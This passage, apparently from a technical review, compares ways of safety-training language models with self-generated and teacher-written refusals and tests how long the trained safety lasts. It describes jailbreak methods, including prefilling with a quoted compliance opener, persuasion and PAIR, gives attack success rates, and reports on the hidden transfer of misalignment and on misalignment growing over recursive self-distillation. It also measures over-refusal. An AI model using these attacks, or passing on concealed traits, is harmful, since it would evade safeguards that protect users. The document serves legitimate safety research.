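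This result slightly weakens the separability explanation, since near-perfect training figures don't always come from a difference in authorship. Refusals and harmful answers are easy to tell apart no matter who writes them.

Mixed sources can work well when a judge scores every response. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested models that use simulated tools to carry out mostly legitimate but risky tasks, such as deleting files to free disk space. Plaut had 27 models attempt 144 tasks, and two judge models scored every attempt for safety from 0 to 3. The scores of the two responses in a pair had to differ by at least two points.

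Training four students on half the tasks made them much safer on the other half, even though a different judge scored the test. One student, Mistral NeMo, had contributed no data, but its results were similar to the others'. Safer students were also less helpful. Plaut didn't train any student on its own attempts alone, so the experiment shows that mixing sources can work, but not that it works as well as self-generation.

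### Building pairs without an easy shortcut

Several recent methods sample both responses from the student and use an outside model to rank them. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses to each safety prompt, and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, scored them from 1 to 5. They paired the highest-scoring response with a lowest-scoring one and dropped the pair if one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

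*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes a method for prompts that combine a difficult safety request with an ordinary one. The student answers each version of a prompt eight times, and Llama Guard classifies the answers. The method discards versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. For the rest, it pairs the safe answer that a reward model scores highest with the unsafe answer that it scores lowest. This depends on the student sometimes giving a safe answer without help, the same limitation that made plain sampling fail for ThinkSafe. Preference training also needs an unsafe answer.

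Another approach still uses outside text but makes the chosen and rejected responses nearly the same. In *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, Gemini 3.0 Pro takes a good response and introduces one of five kinds of error, such as a break in the logic between steps. A smaller model trained on 3,000 of these altered responses produces more, for a total of 18,654 pairs. Since the rejected response starts as a copy of the chosen one, general writing style does little to distinguish the two. The alterations could still leave a recognizable pattern.

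Filtering pairs can also matter more than having many. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO on 1,000 high-quality pairs gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an attack success rate of 24.0% on prompts that tell the model not to refuse, compared with 25.0% for 5,000 unfiltered pairs and 33.3% for 500 unfiltered pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, 5,406 filtered pairs also beat the larger set they came from.

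## When teacher-written responses still do better

Self-generated responses have done worse than teacher-written ones in some comparisons. Lee and colleagues, who developed the self-generation method ThinkSafe, found that the 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled Llama model was safer after training on STAR-1, whose refusals DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The model's safety average (lower is better) was 13.59% with STAR-1 and 19.09% with ThinkSafe.

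The average understates STAR-1's lead on harmful requests because it also counts needless refusals. On the three tests of harmful requests, the student responded harmfully 14.1% of the time after STAR-1 and 24.9% after ThinkSafe. Most of the gap came from StrongReject, where the rates were 3.5% and 26.5%. But after STAR-1 the student also refused 12.0% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 1.6% after ThinkSafe, and its reasoning score was three points lower.

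### A test by a third group

Liu and colleagues compared both methods with their own, EOPSA, so they had no obvious reason to favor one over the other. They trained three student models with each method, using the released code and official settings. In the table, safety is the average percentage of harmful requests handled safely on four tests, over-refusal is an average over two tests, and reasoning covers four tests of mathematics, science and programming.

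| Student | Training | Safety, % | Over-refusal, % | Reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | None | 54.4 | 0.2 | 62.8 |
| | STAR-1 | 88.3 | 22.8 | 57.3 |
| | ThinkSafe | 79.5 | 2.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | None | 71.4 | 1.2 | 74.7 |
| | STAR-1 | 92.8 | 13.2 | 72.6 |
| | ThinkSafe | 93.0 | 2.8 | 74.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | None | 45.2 | 1.4 | 66.7 |
| | STAR-1 | 92.0 | 29.2 | 66.3 |
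| | ThinkSafe | 70.4 | 4.2 | 64.8 |

The R1-distilled student is the strongest case for teacher-written responses. It mishandled nearly 30% of harmful requests after training with ThinkSafe, and 8% after STAR-1. It also kept more of its reasoning ability with STAR-1, but only by 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues ran the reasoning tests three times, which averages out randomness in sampling answers but not in training. On Qwen3-4B, the teacher's data brought no gain in safety and led to much more over-refusal.

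Whether STAR-1 is the better choice for the R1-distilled student depends on who uses the model. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests that look dangerous, of which 100 really are. At the rates in the table, the STAR-1 student would give about 8 harmful responses and refuse 263 harmless requests, while the ThinkSafe student would give about 30 harmful responses and refuse 38 harmless requests. STAR-1 therefore prevents about one harmful response for every ten extra refusals of harmless requests. Those refusals would be justified for questions about nerve agents but not for questions about kitchen knives.

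The over-refusal probably comes more from STAR-1's lack of harmless requests than from its responses being teacher-written. SafeChain's responses are also teacher-written, but it includes many harmless requests, and students trained on it refuse very little.

### What a student cannot write for itself

ThinkSafe may not work on models with no earlier safety training. Lee and colleagues suggest that such models may need an external teacher or reinforcement learning first.

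The refusal instruction hides part of this problem. ThinkSafe's prompts come with labels, so when the student writes its data it doesn't have to work out which requests are harmful, but it still has to explain why they are. For example, a small model told that a request to mix two cleaning products in a closed room is harmful might refuse because the mixture would ruin the floor, without knowing that it gives off a toxic gas. DeepSeek-R1 would almost certainly mention the gas. If the small model is then trained on its own reasoning, it has no grounds for refusing the same request from someone who doesn't care about the floor.

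The weakest student in the experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, fits this account. When Fu and colleagues repeated ThinkSafe on this model and updated all of its weights, it still gave harmful responses 42.0% of the time on average. In the original STAR-1 experiments, the same model reached an average safety rate of 90.3%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different tests and STAR-1 students refuse more requests of every kind, but the choice of tests is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

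Training can make a student safer than its instructed behavior, though. In the EOPSA experiments, Qwen3-1.7B's safety gain from training was 137% of the gain its teacher got from the hidden instruction. Training can make a model refuse nearly always where it used to refuse inconsistently. It is much less clear how training on its own text could teach a model a distinction it never draws.

The filter also limits self-generated data, because it can discard a bad response but can't write a better one. Llama Guard checks only whether a response is safe, so it would accept the refusal about the floor. A developer could use a stricter filter that also scores the reasoning, as STAR-1's did. SIGMA's rubrics do something similar. The better judgment can come from an outside model that grades the student's responses instead of replacing them. This keeps the student's style, but it works only if the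 student sometimes writes a good response.

### Flaws that the student passes to itself

A student's own samples can't correct it. If y is a response that the model p gives with probability p(y), the average push that training on unselected samples exerts on the weights is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Any improvement has to come from the instruction, the filter or the way the developers sample. Flaws that none of these address will stay.

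Some faults may even grow when a model trains on its own responses. Lee and colleagues sampled ThinkSafe's data at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier by raising each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescaling. If a model normally lectures the user in 10% of its responses, only about 2.5% of the samples will contain a lecture. If it does so in 60%, about 66% will. Lee and colleagues also excluded the least likely tokens, which removes the rarest faults. So training on a model's own unfiltered samples can clean up a slightly flawed model and make a badly flawed one worse. Real responses involve many such choices, so these figures are only a guide to the direction of the change.

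Filtering by content may not remove a flaw either. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that didn't fit a strict format, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a misaligned teacher made the student misaligned as well, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations. The effect also appeared with code and written reasoning, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models.

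A simplified version of their theorem shows why the common origin matters. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ₀ + d, where θ₀ is the shared starting point and d is the small change that produced the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about Jd, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one small step toward the teacher's output moves by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between that movement and d is η‖Jd‖², which is never negative. So whatever the inputs are about, any movement the student makes along d is toward the teacher's weights. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights.

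When a model generates its own training data, the student and the data's writer have the closest possible common origin. In ThinkSafe, the data can't introduce the frozen copy's flaws because the student already has them. But thousands of the copy's answers to harmless requests pull the student back toward the copy as the refusals move it away. This protects the student's abilities, and by the same reasoning it may protect its faults. The risk is greater if a developer uses one version of a model to write data for another, for example by training an earlier, cleaner version on a fine-tuned version's refusals. An unrelated teacher wouldn't pass on hidden traits in this way. It would still pass on visible faults, as SafeChain's rather unsafe teacher did, but a filter might catch those.

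This is an inference from experiments on other kinds of data. The comparisons of ThinkSafe and STAR-1 didn't test for hidden traits.

### How much of the result is the training method?

Lee et al. and Liu et al. each trained the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled student on self-generated responses and on teacher-written ones, and got opposite results. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on the three tests both papers used, and the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests that the student refused.

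| Test | STAR-1, in ThinkSafe's experiments | ThinkSafe, in its own experiments | STAR-1, in EOPSA's experiments | ThinkSafe, in EOPSA's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 53.0 | 40.2 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| StrongReject | 47.9 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 39.3 |
| WildJailbreak | 48.8 | 35.4 | 12.8 | 32.0 |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 2.4 | 0.4 | 34.4 | 1.6 |

ThinkSafe's figures are fairly similar in the two sets of experiments, but STAR-1's differ widely. Earlier results for STAR-1 agree with those of Liu and colleagues. Wang, Tu and colleagues, who built STAR-1, reported a safety rate of 93.3% for this student, and Zhang, Loye and colleagues measured 34.0% over-refusal in the finished model. The STAR-1 student in ThinkSafe's experiments seems to have barely learned to refuse.

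The likely reason is LoRA, which Lee and colleagues used for every method. Instead of changing a weight matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it, so the model uses

W + (α/r) BA,

where r is the width of the thin matrices and α sets the strength of the addition. With r = 32, as in ThinkSafe, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 keeps its 16.8 million original weights and gains about 262,000 trainable ones, or 1.6% as many. Lee and colleagues applied this to only two of the matrices in each layer. B normally starts at zero, so the addition has no effect until training has gone on for a while. STAR-1 is also much smaller than ThinkSafe's dataset, and a small dataset probably suffers more from a gentle method than a large one does.

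LoRA may also have made ThinkSafe look less harmful to reasoning than it is. In the original ThinkSafe experiments, which used LoRA, Qwen3-0.6B lost one point of reasoning accuracy. When Fu and colleagues updated all of the weights, the same model lost 7.4 points. They used a different set of benchmarks, but that doesn't explain the difference, because on the three tests that both groups used (GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA), the average loss was 1.0 point with LoRA and 9.3 points with full fine-tuning.

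The method also worked much better with full fine-tuning. Harmful responses fell from 65.9% to 19.0% on average, compared with 62.6% to 37.4% with LoRA. LoRA apparently limited the benefit along with the damage, though the groups also used different batch sizes, which may explain some of the difference.

Over-refusal changed the most. After full fine-tuning on ThinkSafe's data, Qwen3-0.6B refused 24.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, up from 0.2%. On XSTest, the only over-refusal test in the original experiments, its refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. The pattern was similar in the other four students. On average, the five refused 17.7% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests and 2.0% of XSTest's. Students trained on SafeChain refused only 1.8% of the WildJailbreak requests, but they also gave far more harmful responses.

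Both re-runs also tested programming, which the original tests left out. HumanEval scores fell by 1.2 to 10.4 points in all eight students that the two groups trained with ThinkSafe. This isn't conclusive, because HumanEval is a small test and scores on MBPP, the easier programming test, rose in four of the five students tested on it.

### Other uneven conditions

In many of these experiments, the same classifier filters the training data and evaluates the trained model. Suppose a student answers 500 of 1,000 harmful requests harmfully, and the classifier detects 450 of those responses. Training on the filtered data mostly teaches the student to avoid the kinds of harmful response that the classifier can detect. If 100 harmful responses remain after training and the classifier detects 30, the reported rate has fallen from 45% to 3%, while the true rate has fallen from 50% to 10%.

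ThinkSafe has this problem, although its results barely changed when WildGuard did the filtering. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments have it too. STAR-1 avoids the problem because GPT-4o filtered its data.

The amount of data also matters. SafePath, another method in Lee and colleagues' comparison, trains the student to begin its reasoning with a sentence about thinking of safety first. Training on its original 400 examples left Qwen3-8B's safety average at 20.7%, slightly worse than the 19.6% before training. Training on the same prompts as ThinkSafe lowered the average to 11.5%. ThinkSafe still did better, at 4.5%, but the difference in data accounted for more than half of the original gap. Lee and colleagues didn't run the same test for STAR-1.

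Even before training, the papers report different scores for the same model. On HarmBench, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful responses 52.7% of the time in ThinkSafe's experiments, 63.0% in Fu and colleagues' and 42.5% in Liu and colleagues'. A reader who compares methods across these papers could therefore be misled by a 20-point difference that existed before training.

All three groups also found their own method best overall. Researchers know how to tune their own method and usually run the others with default settings, so this could happen without dishonesty.

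### A checklist for comparisons

- Look up the baseline's score in its original paper. If the new experiment gives a much worse one, find out why before believing the comparison.
- Check which weights each method trained, and at what learning rate. Small losses with LoRA may not hold with full fine-tuning.
- Multiply the number of examples by the number of passes for each method, and compare the share of harmless requests.
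- See whether the teacher received the same refusal instruction as the student. Otherwise the experiment compares instructions as well as authors.
- Find out who filtered the data and who judged the final responses. At least one of them should be a different model, and a sample of human judgments is better still.
- Read harmful responses and over-refusal separately, because a combined score can hide a large change in either. The harmless requests should include some that resemble jailbreaks.
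- Compare changes from each paper's own untrained model, on the tests that the papers share. Check that the capability tests cover programming as well as mathematics.
- Ask how many times the researchers repeated the training, and whether they used the test scores to choose which saved version of the model to report. Fu and colleagues did this when they compared types of KL divergence.
- Give extra weight to a result from a group whose own method isn't one of the two in question.

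## Testing whether the safe behavior lasts

Most of the comparisons so far tested students right after safety training, on fixed lists of harmful requests. A student that does well on such a list can still fail later, under attack or after further fine-tuning, and researchers test for these failures separately.

In an attack test, the attacker changes the text the student reads, either the request or the first words of the reply, but not the student's weights. In a fine-tuning test, researchers train the finished student on another task and then repeat the safety tests. Only people who can change the weights can weaken a model through fine-tuning, but that includes everyone who downloads an open model, most of whom mean no harm. Passing one test doesn't imply passing the other, because attackers look for harmful requests that the refusals never covered, while fine-tuning can remove refusals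 that used to work.

### Attacks on the finished model

Fu and colleagues attacked their OPSA students, which learned by on-policy self-distillation, and ThinkSafe students, which learned from fixed self-generated refusals. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and four kinds of attack:

- *Human jailbreaks* wrap the request in one of 113 templates that people wrote.
- *Prefilling* writes the opening words for the model. Here the words went at the start of the reasoning: "Okay, let's provide clear instructions to assist the user".
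- *Persuasion* has another model reword the request with five persuasive techniques.
- *PAIR* keeps revising the request after seeing the student's replies.

A classifier made for HarmBench scored the results, instead of the Llama Guard model that had filtered ThinkSafe's data. It scored only the final answers, so harmful details in the reasoning didn't count. The table shows the average attack success rate, in percent, across five students.

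| Attack | Before this training | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Students on which OPSA did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human jailbreaks | 47.2 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 3 of 5 |
| Prefilling | 36.3 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Persuasion | 16.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3 of 5, with one tie |
| PAIR | 42.8 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 2 of 5 |

OPSA did better in 13 of the 20 comparisons, but five of those 13 were on prefilling attacks. On the other attacks, the two methods were about equal on average.

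No prefilling attempt succeeded against OPSA's 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 students, which fits the idea that on-policy training gives a student practice at stopping after a bad start. PAIR instead searches for a version of the request that the student will answer. Practice at stopping probably helps less when the request gives the student no reason to stop. PAIR's success rate against Qwen3-0.6B was 33.8% with OPSA and 25.8% with ThinkSafe. Fu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter attacker, which is smaller than the usual one, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often against both.

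Some of OPSA's resistance to attacks may also come from general caution. Qwen3-1.7B was the only student on which OPSA beat ThinkSafe under all four attacks, and also the one that OPSA made much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### Average success and success on any attempt

Even when the average success rate is low, an attacker who keeps trying can get most requests answered. Fu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with human jailbreaks, making 339 attempts at each of 159 requests, three with each template. The average success rate was 1.4% with ThinkSafe and 0.7% with OPSA, but at least one attempt succeeded for 90.6% of the requests with ThinkSafe (about 144) and 61.6% with OPSA (about 98).

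If each attempt succeeded independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in N attempts would be

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

With q = 0.007 and N = 339, this is about 91%. The measured figure for OPSA is lower because the successes were concentrated on certain requests. Someone who tried every template could still get a harmful answer to most of the requests.

The average better describes the risk from a person who tries one template, while the any-attempt figure better describes the risk from a person who tries them all. OPSA did better on the any-attempt figure in 14 of the 20 comparisons and tied in one. This figure isn't comparable between attacks, because persuasion had 15 attempts per request while prefilling and PAIR had three.

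These tests compare how well two ways of using the student's own behavior resist attack. They included no student trained on a teacher's responses, so they don't show whether either way resists attack better than training on SafeChain or STAR-1 would. RealSafe-R1 also used PAIR, but with different requests and scoring.

Other work on self-written safety data also shows a gap between fixed tests and adaptive attacks. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), a model writes its own safety guidelines and then learns to follow them without being shown them. As the training set grew, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of safe responses to harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose from 62.9% to 98.1%. Training also helped against attacks that adapted to the model, but the model remained substantially vulnerable. Over-refusal rose sharply once the training set had more than 150 to 200 examples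 of each kind.

### Safety that survives mathematics training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as it did when Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat on the GSM8K math problems. Shang and colleagues looked for a way to prevent this weakening that doesn't depend on how the later training is done.

The starting point was SafeLM-1.7B, a small safety-pretrained model. Its developers scored web documents for risk, rewrote the moderately unsafe ones as safe text with more context, and turned the worst into refusal dialogues and educational articles. Training the model on GSM8K barely changes its refusals. But it isn't very capable. After instruction training, it averages 27.4% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2-1.7B, its counterpart with ordinary pretraining. Safety pretraining is also too expensive to repeat for every model.

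Shang and colleagues therefore used SafeLM as the teacher for SmolLM2 in on-policy distillation. The student writes up to 256 tokens in response to prompts from SafeLM's safety pretraining data, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two models over the student's 16 likeliest tokens. SafeLM in this form has had no instruction training, so the student also trains on ordinary instruction and safety examples. The total loss is

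L = 0.7 × (distillation loss) + 0.3 × (supervised fine-tuning loss).

Next, every student was trained for one pass over GSM8K. The table shows the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests before and after this training, and general ability before it. The last row shows SafeLM itself after the usual instruction and safety training.

| Teacher | Who writes the distillation text | Attack success before, % | Attack success after, % | Rise, points | General ability, % |
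|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary safety training) | – | 2.58 | 14.16 | 11.58 | 48.0 |
| SafeLM | Student | 0.16 | 5.16 | 5.00 | 48.2 |
| SafeLM | Teacher | 0.31 | 15.47 | 15.16 | 46.5 |
| Model made safe only by post-training | Student | 1.78 | 15.82 | 14.04 | 48.1 |
| SafeLM itself | – | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 27.4 |

All of the students looked safe before the mathematics training, so testing only then would have given a developer little reason to prefer one over another. Afterwards, the student trained on its own samples under SafeLM's supervision was by far the safest, and it had kept its general ability.

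The two controls separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the text. Training on the student's own text with a teacher made safe only by post-training gave a rise of 14.04 points, and training on text that SafeLM wrote gave a rise of 15.16 points. Both controls did worse than ordinary safety training, so the benefit required both a safety-pretrained teacher and the student's own text. However, the control with SafeLM's text also switched from reverse to forward KL, which could account for some of the difference.

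Shang and colleagues looked for an explanation in word probabilities. They had the original SmolLM2 continue harmful prompts, then checked how likely each trained model was to write the same harmful words at the same points. On-policy training with SafeLM made the words much less likely, off-policy training had a smaller effect, and ordinary safety training changed little. This suggests that ordinary training can teach a model to refuse while barely lowering the probability of harmful continuations. But the published comparison shows only five words, which the researchers picked because both SafeLM and the on-policy student strongly suppress them, so it favors the on-policy method.

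In one example, the student learned to refuse a HarmBench request for the best tools for scraping email addresses from websites. After 250 training steps, it apologized but then offered information about popular tools. After 500 steps, it refused without naming any.

### Larger students and images

A small safe teacher is most useful if it can supervise larger models. Shang and colleagues tested two Llama students, which split text into tokens differently from SafeLM. For example, SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama splits it into "ammon" and "ium". The researchers grouped the tokens so that each group covered the same text in SafeLM and Llama, then compared the groups' probabilities.

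| Student | Attack success after GSM8K, ordinary safety training, % | Attack success after GSM8K, SafeLM as teacher, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 18.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 16.7 | 11.9 |

The benefit was smaller than for SmolLM2 but still substantial, and general ability was about the same or slightly better. The benefit depended on aligning the two models' vocabularies. When Shang and colleagues matched tokens by position instead, the smaller Llama student reached 23.6%, worse than with ordinary safety training.

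The supervised part of the loss also helped the safe behavior last. When the smaller Llama student was trained on safety alone, without that part, its general ability fell from 51.1% to 47.4%, and attack success rose by 13.5 points instead of 9.9.

SafeLM reads only text, but its supervision also helped a student model that takes images. Fine-tuning a safety-trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with pictures raised its attack success rate from 0% to 33.3%. With SafeLM's supervision added, the rate rose to only 8.8%.

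### When the later data is harmful

People can also deliberately fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. Shang and colleagues simulated this by replacing part of the GSM8K data with harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. They measured attack success on other BeaverTails questions, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

With no harmful examples, attack success was 21.4% for the SmolLM2 student that learned from SafeLM and 38.4% for the one with ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful examples, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%. At 20% and above, the two students showed no real difference. SafeLM itself was more durable, with attack success of 23.2% at 20% harmful examples and 40.8% at 40%. Much of its durability therefore didn't transfer to the student.

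Pretraining for safety has limits too. In *Beyond Safe Data*, SafeLM's attack success rate rose above 75% after deliberately harmful fine-tuning, while a model that had learned during pretraining to write regular reflections on safety stayed much safer. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher, so it's unclear whether another would pass on more of its resistance.

Their experiments also don't show whether a student's own refusals last longer than a teacher's. In the best setup, the student wrote the text but learned from another model's probabilities. No one seems to have published the more direct test of training one copy of a student on its own refusals and another on a teacher's refusals to the same requests, then fine-tuning both on harmful data.

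It's hard to predict whether self-generated or teacher-written refusals would last longer. If safety training wears off because it changes the weights so little, self-generated refusals might be easier to undo. But on-policy methods such as OPSA change the first few tokens of a response more thoroughly than fixed data does, which might help the refusals last.

### Mixing safety responses into later training

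A developer who controls the later fine-tuning can mix safety examples into it. The natural choice is the data from the model's original safety training, but companies rarely release it, so Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model write a substitute.

They tell the model that it refused a request because of concerns about, say, theft, and ask it to repeat the request. They begin its reply with "Sure, the specific request is", so the model invents one. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics, then remove duplicates and off-topic requests. The model answers the remaining requests, and WildGuard flags the unsafe answers. For each unsafe answer, the model sees the request again with the words "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it." The new refusal replaces the unsafe answer, much as in ThinkSafe. The whole process takes about 13 minutes per model on one high-end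 GPU.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on five ordinary tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. Safety examples made up 10% of the data. For comparison, they used the supposedly safe examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table shows the average percentage of harmful responses on four safety tests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Model's own responses |
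|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 31.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.4 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 42.2 | 10.7 |
| Mistral | 37.3 | 45.5 | 12.8 | 43.4 | 13.7 |

The models' own responses worked best for three models, and Aegis worked slightly better for Mistral. BeaverTails made three models far less safe than adding nothing did, perhaps because some of its examples are poor. OLMo 2's original safety data is public, and using it gave 0.6%, about the same as using the model's own responses.

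This is the closest available test of how self-generated and outside text compare in later fine-tuning, but the datasets differ in their requests as well as their responses. A further experiment suggests that who wrote the responses wasn't the main factor. Llama 3's harmful rate was 5.9% with its unfiltered responses, 5.0% with the unsafe ones removed, and 0.6% with the unsafe ones replaced by refusals. Most of the improvement came from adding refusals to requests that the model should have refused but had answered. A stronger model could also have written those refusals, but Fang and colleagues didn't test this.

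They also didn't measure over-refusal, and they used WildGuard both to check the training data and to judge the final responses. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks usually changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of pronoun meaning, although its results on that test varied widely between runs.

### Why similar data might help

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a limit on how much safety a model can lose when its later training includes substitute safety data. Let F be the loss on the new task, S the loss on the substitute data, and λ the weight on S. Training looks for the model θ that minimizes F + λS. Let m be a model that fits the substitute data perfectly. The argument starts with these steps:

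1. Since θ minimizes the total, F(θ) + λS(θ) ≤ F(m) + λS(m).
2. Rearranging gives S(θ) − S(m) ≤ [F(m) − F(θ)] / λ.
3. If losses can't exceed some fixed size, the right side is at most a constant divided by λ.

Chen and colleagues then add terms for how much the substitute data's requests and responses differ from the original's. The smaller these differences are, the lower the limit on how much safety can be lost. Fang and colleagues use this to argue for self-generated data, since OLMo 2's responses resembled its original safety data much more than the public datasets did.

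However, the theorem doesn't predict their results very well. With 10% safety data, λ is 0.1/0.9, so the constant in the third step is multiplied by 9. With 30%, it is multiplied by only 2.3, so the risk should be lower. But after GSM8K training, Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 0.86% of WildJailbreak prompts with 10% safety data and 8.07% with 30%. The theorem concerns the loss at the ideal end of training, and a low limit on that loss doesn't guarantee fewer harmful responses.

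In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues first trained a Llama 2 model on answers from GPT-4. During later training, they mixed in answers from either GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model, both responding to the same new set of requests. GPT-4's answers better preserved what the Llama model had learned. So the best author of substitute data may be whoever wrote the original data, which for many models is an external teacher. But the experiment used general instructions and measured training loss, not harmful responses.

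### Choosing a few good examples

Developers may need very few safety examples if they choose them well. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary examples plus safety examples with responses written by another language model. They sorted the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused. Refusals of harmful requests worked best, so they selected these evenly across categories of harm.

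The model's harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.19 with 150 selected refusals, 1.48 with 150 random safety examples, and 2.37 with none. The advantage mostly disappeared with 1,000 examples, when the scores were 0.53 for selected examples and 0.57 for random ones, and over-refusal rose as the researchers added more. The main model seems to have been the pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training to lose, but the method also helped Llama 3 Instruct, which did. With 100 examples, Llama 3 Instruct scored 0.70 when they were selected and 0.83 when they were random.

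Pham and colleagues' result agrees with the GR-SAP experiment on Llama 3. In both experiments, clear refusals of harmful requests did much more than a general mixture of safe responses. The student wrote the refusals in one experiment, and a different model wrote them in the other.

A separate safety-trained model can also supervise the later training. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), this teacher guides a base model that hasn't had safety training as the researchers fine-tune it on users' data. They tested the method on data that was up to half harmful, and it gave the best results in most settings. The teacher recognized between 80% and 93% of the harmful prompts in five test sets.

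All of these methods work only if whoever runs the fine-tuning cooperates. They suit a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but they can't stop someone who downloads a model to remove its refusals. In that case, only safety already in the weights could help.

### Repeated training on a model's own output

Later training can weaken refusals even without outside data. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to match their own behavior and found that the models became less safe.

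The test used self-distillation on 20 harmful prompts that the models initially refused or answered safely. The teacher's hidden text was a short message, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither message makes the original models more likely to comply with harmful requests. After each round, the updated student became the next teacher.

The researchers tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which contains 440 unsafe requests. With "Excellent" as the message and the teacher writing the responses, the share of requests answered rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3-14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4, a Microsoft model of the same size. When the student wrote the responses, the final share was between 47% and 57%. The effect grew with model size. Performance on mathematics stayed intact, so ordinary capability tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

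Harmless prompts could cause the same failure when the researchers selected them for their effect on the weights, but randomly generated ones didn't. The reported figures are close to a worst case, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the point in training where the models scored as least safe on validation tests.

The result doesn't show that ThinkSafe or OPSA makes models unsafe. Both use an instruction to refuse, and when Abdel Sadek and colleagues used "Do not help with my request" as the message, harmful compliance stayed about the same or fell. Both also keep the teacher frozen, which prevents small changes from building up over rounds.
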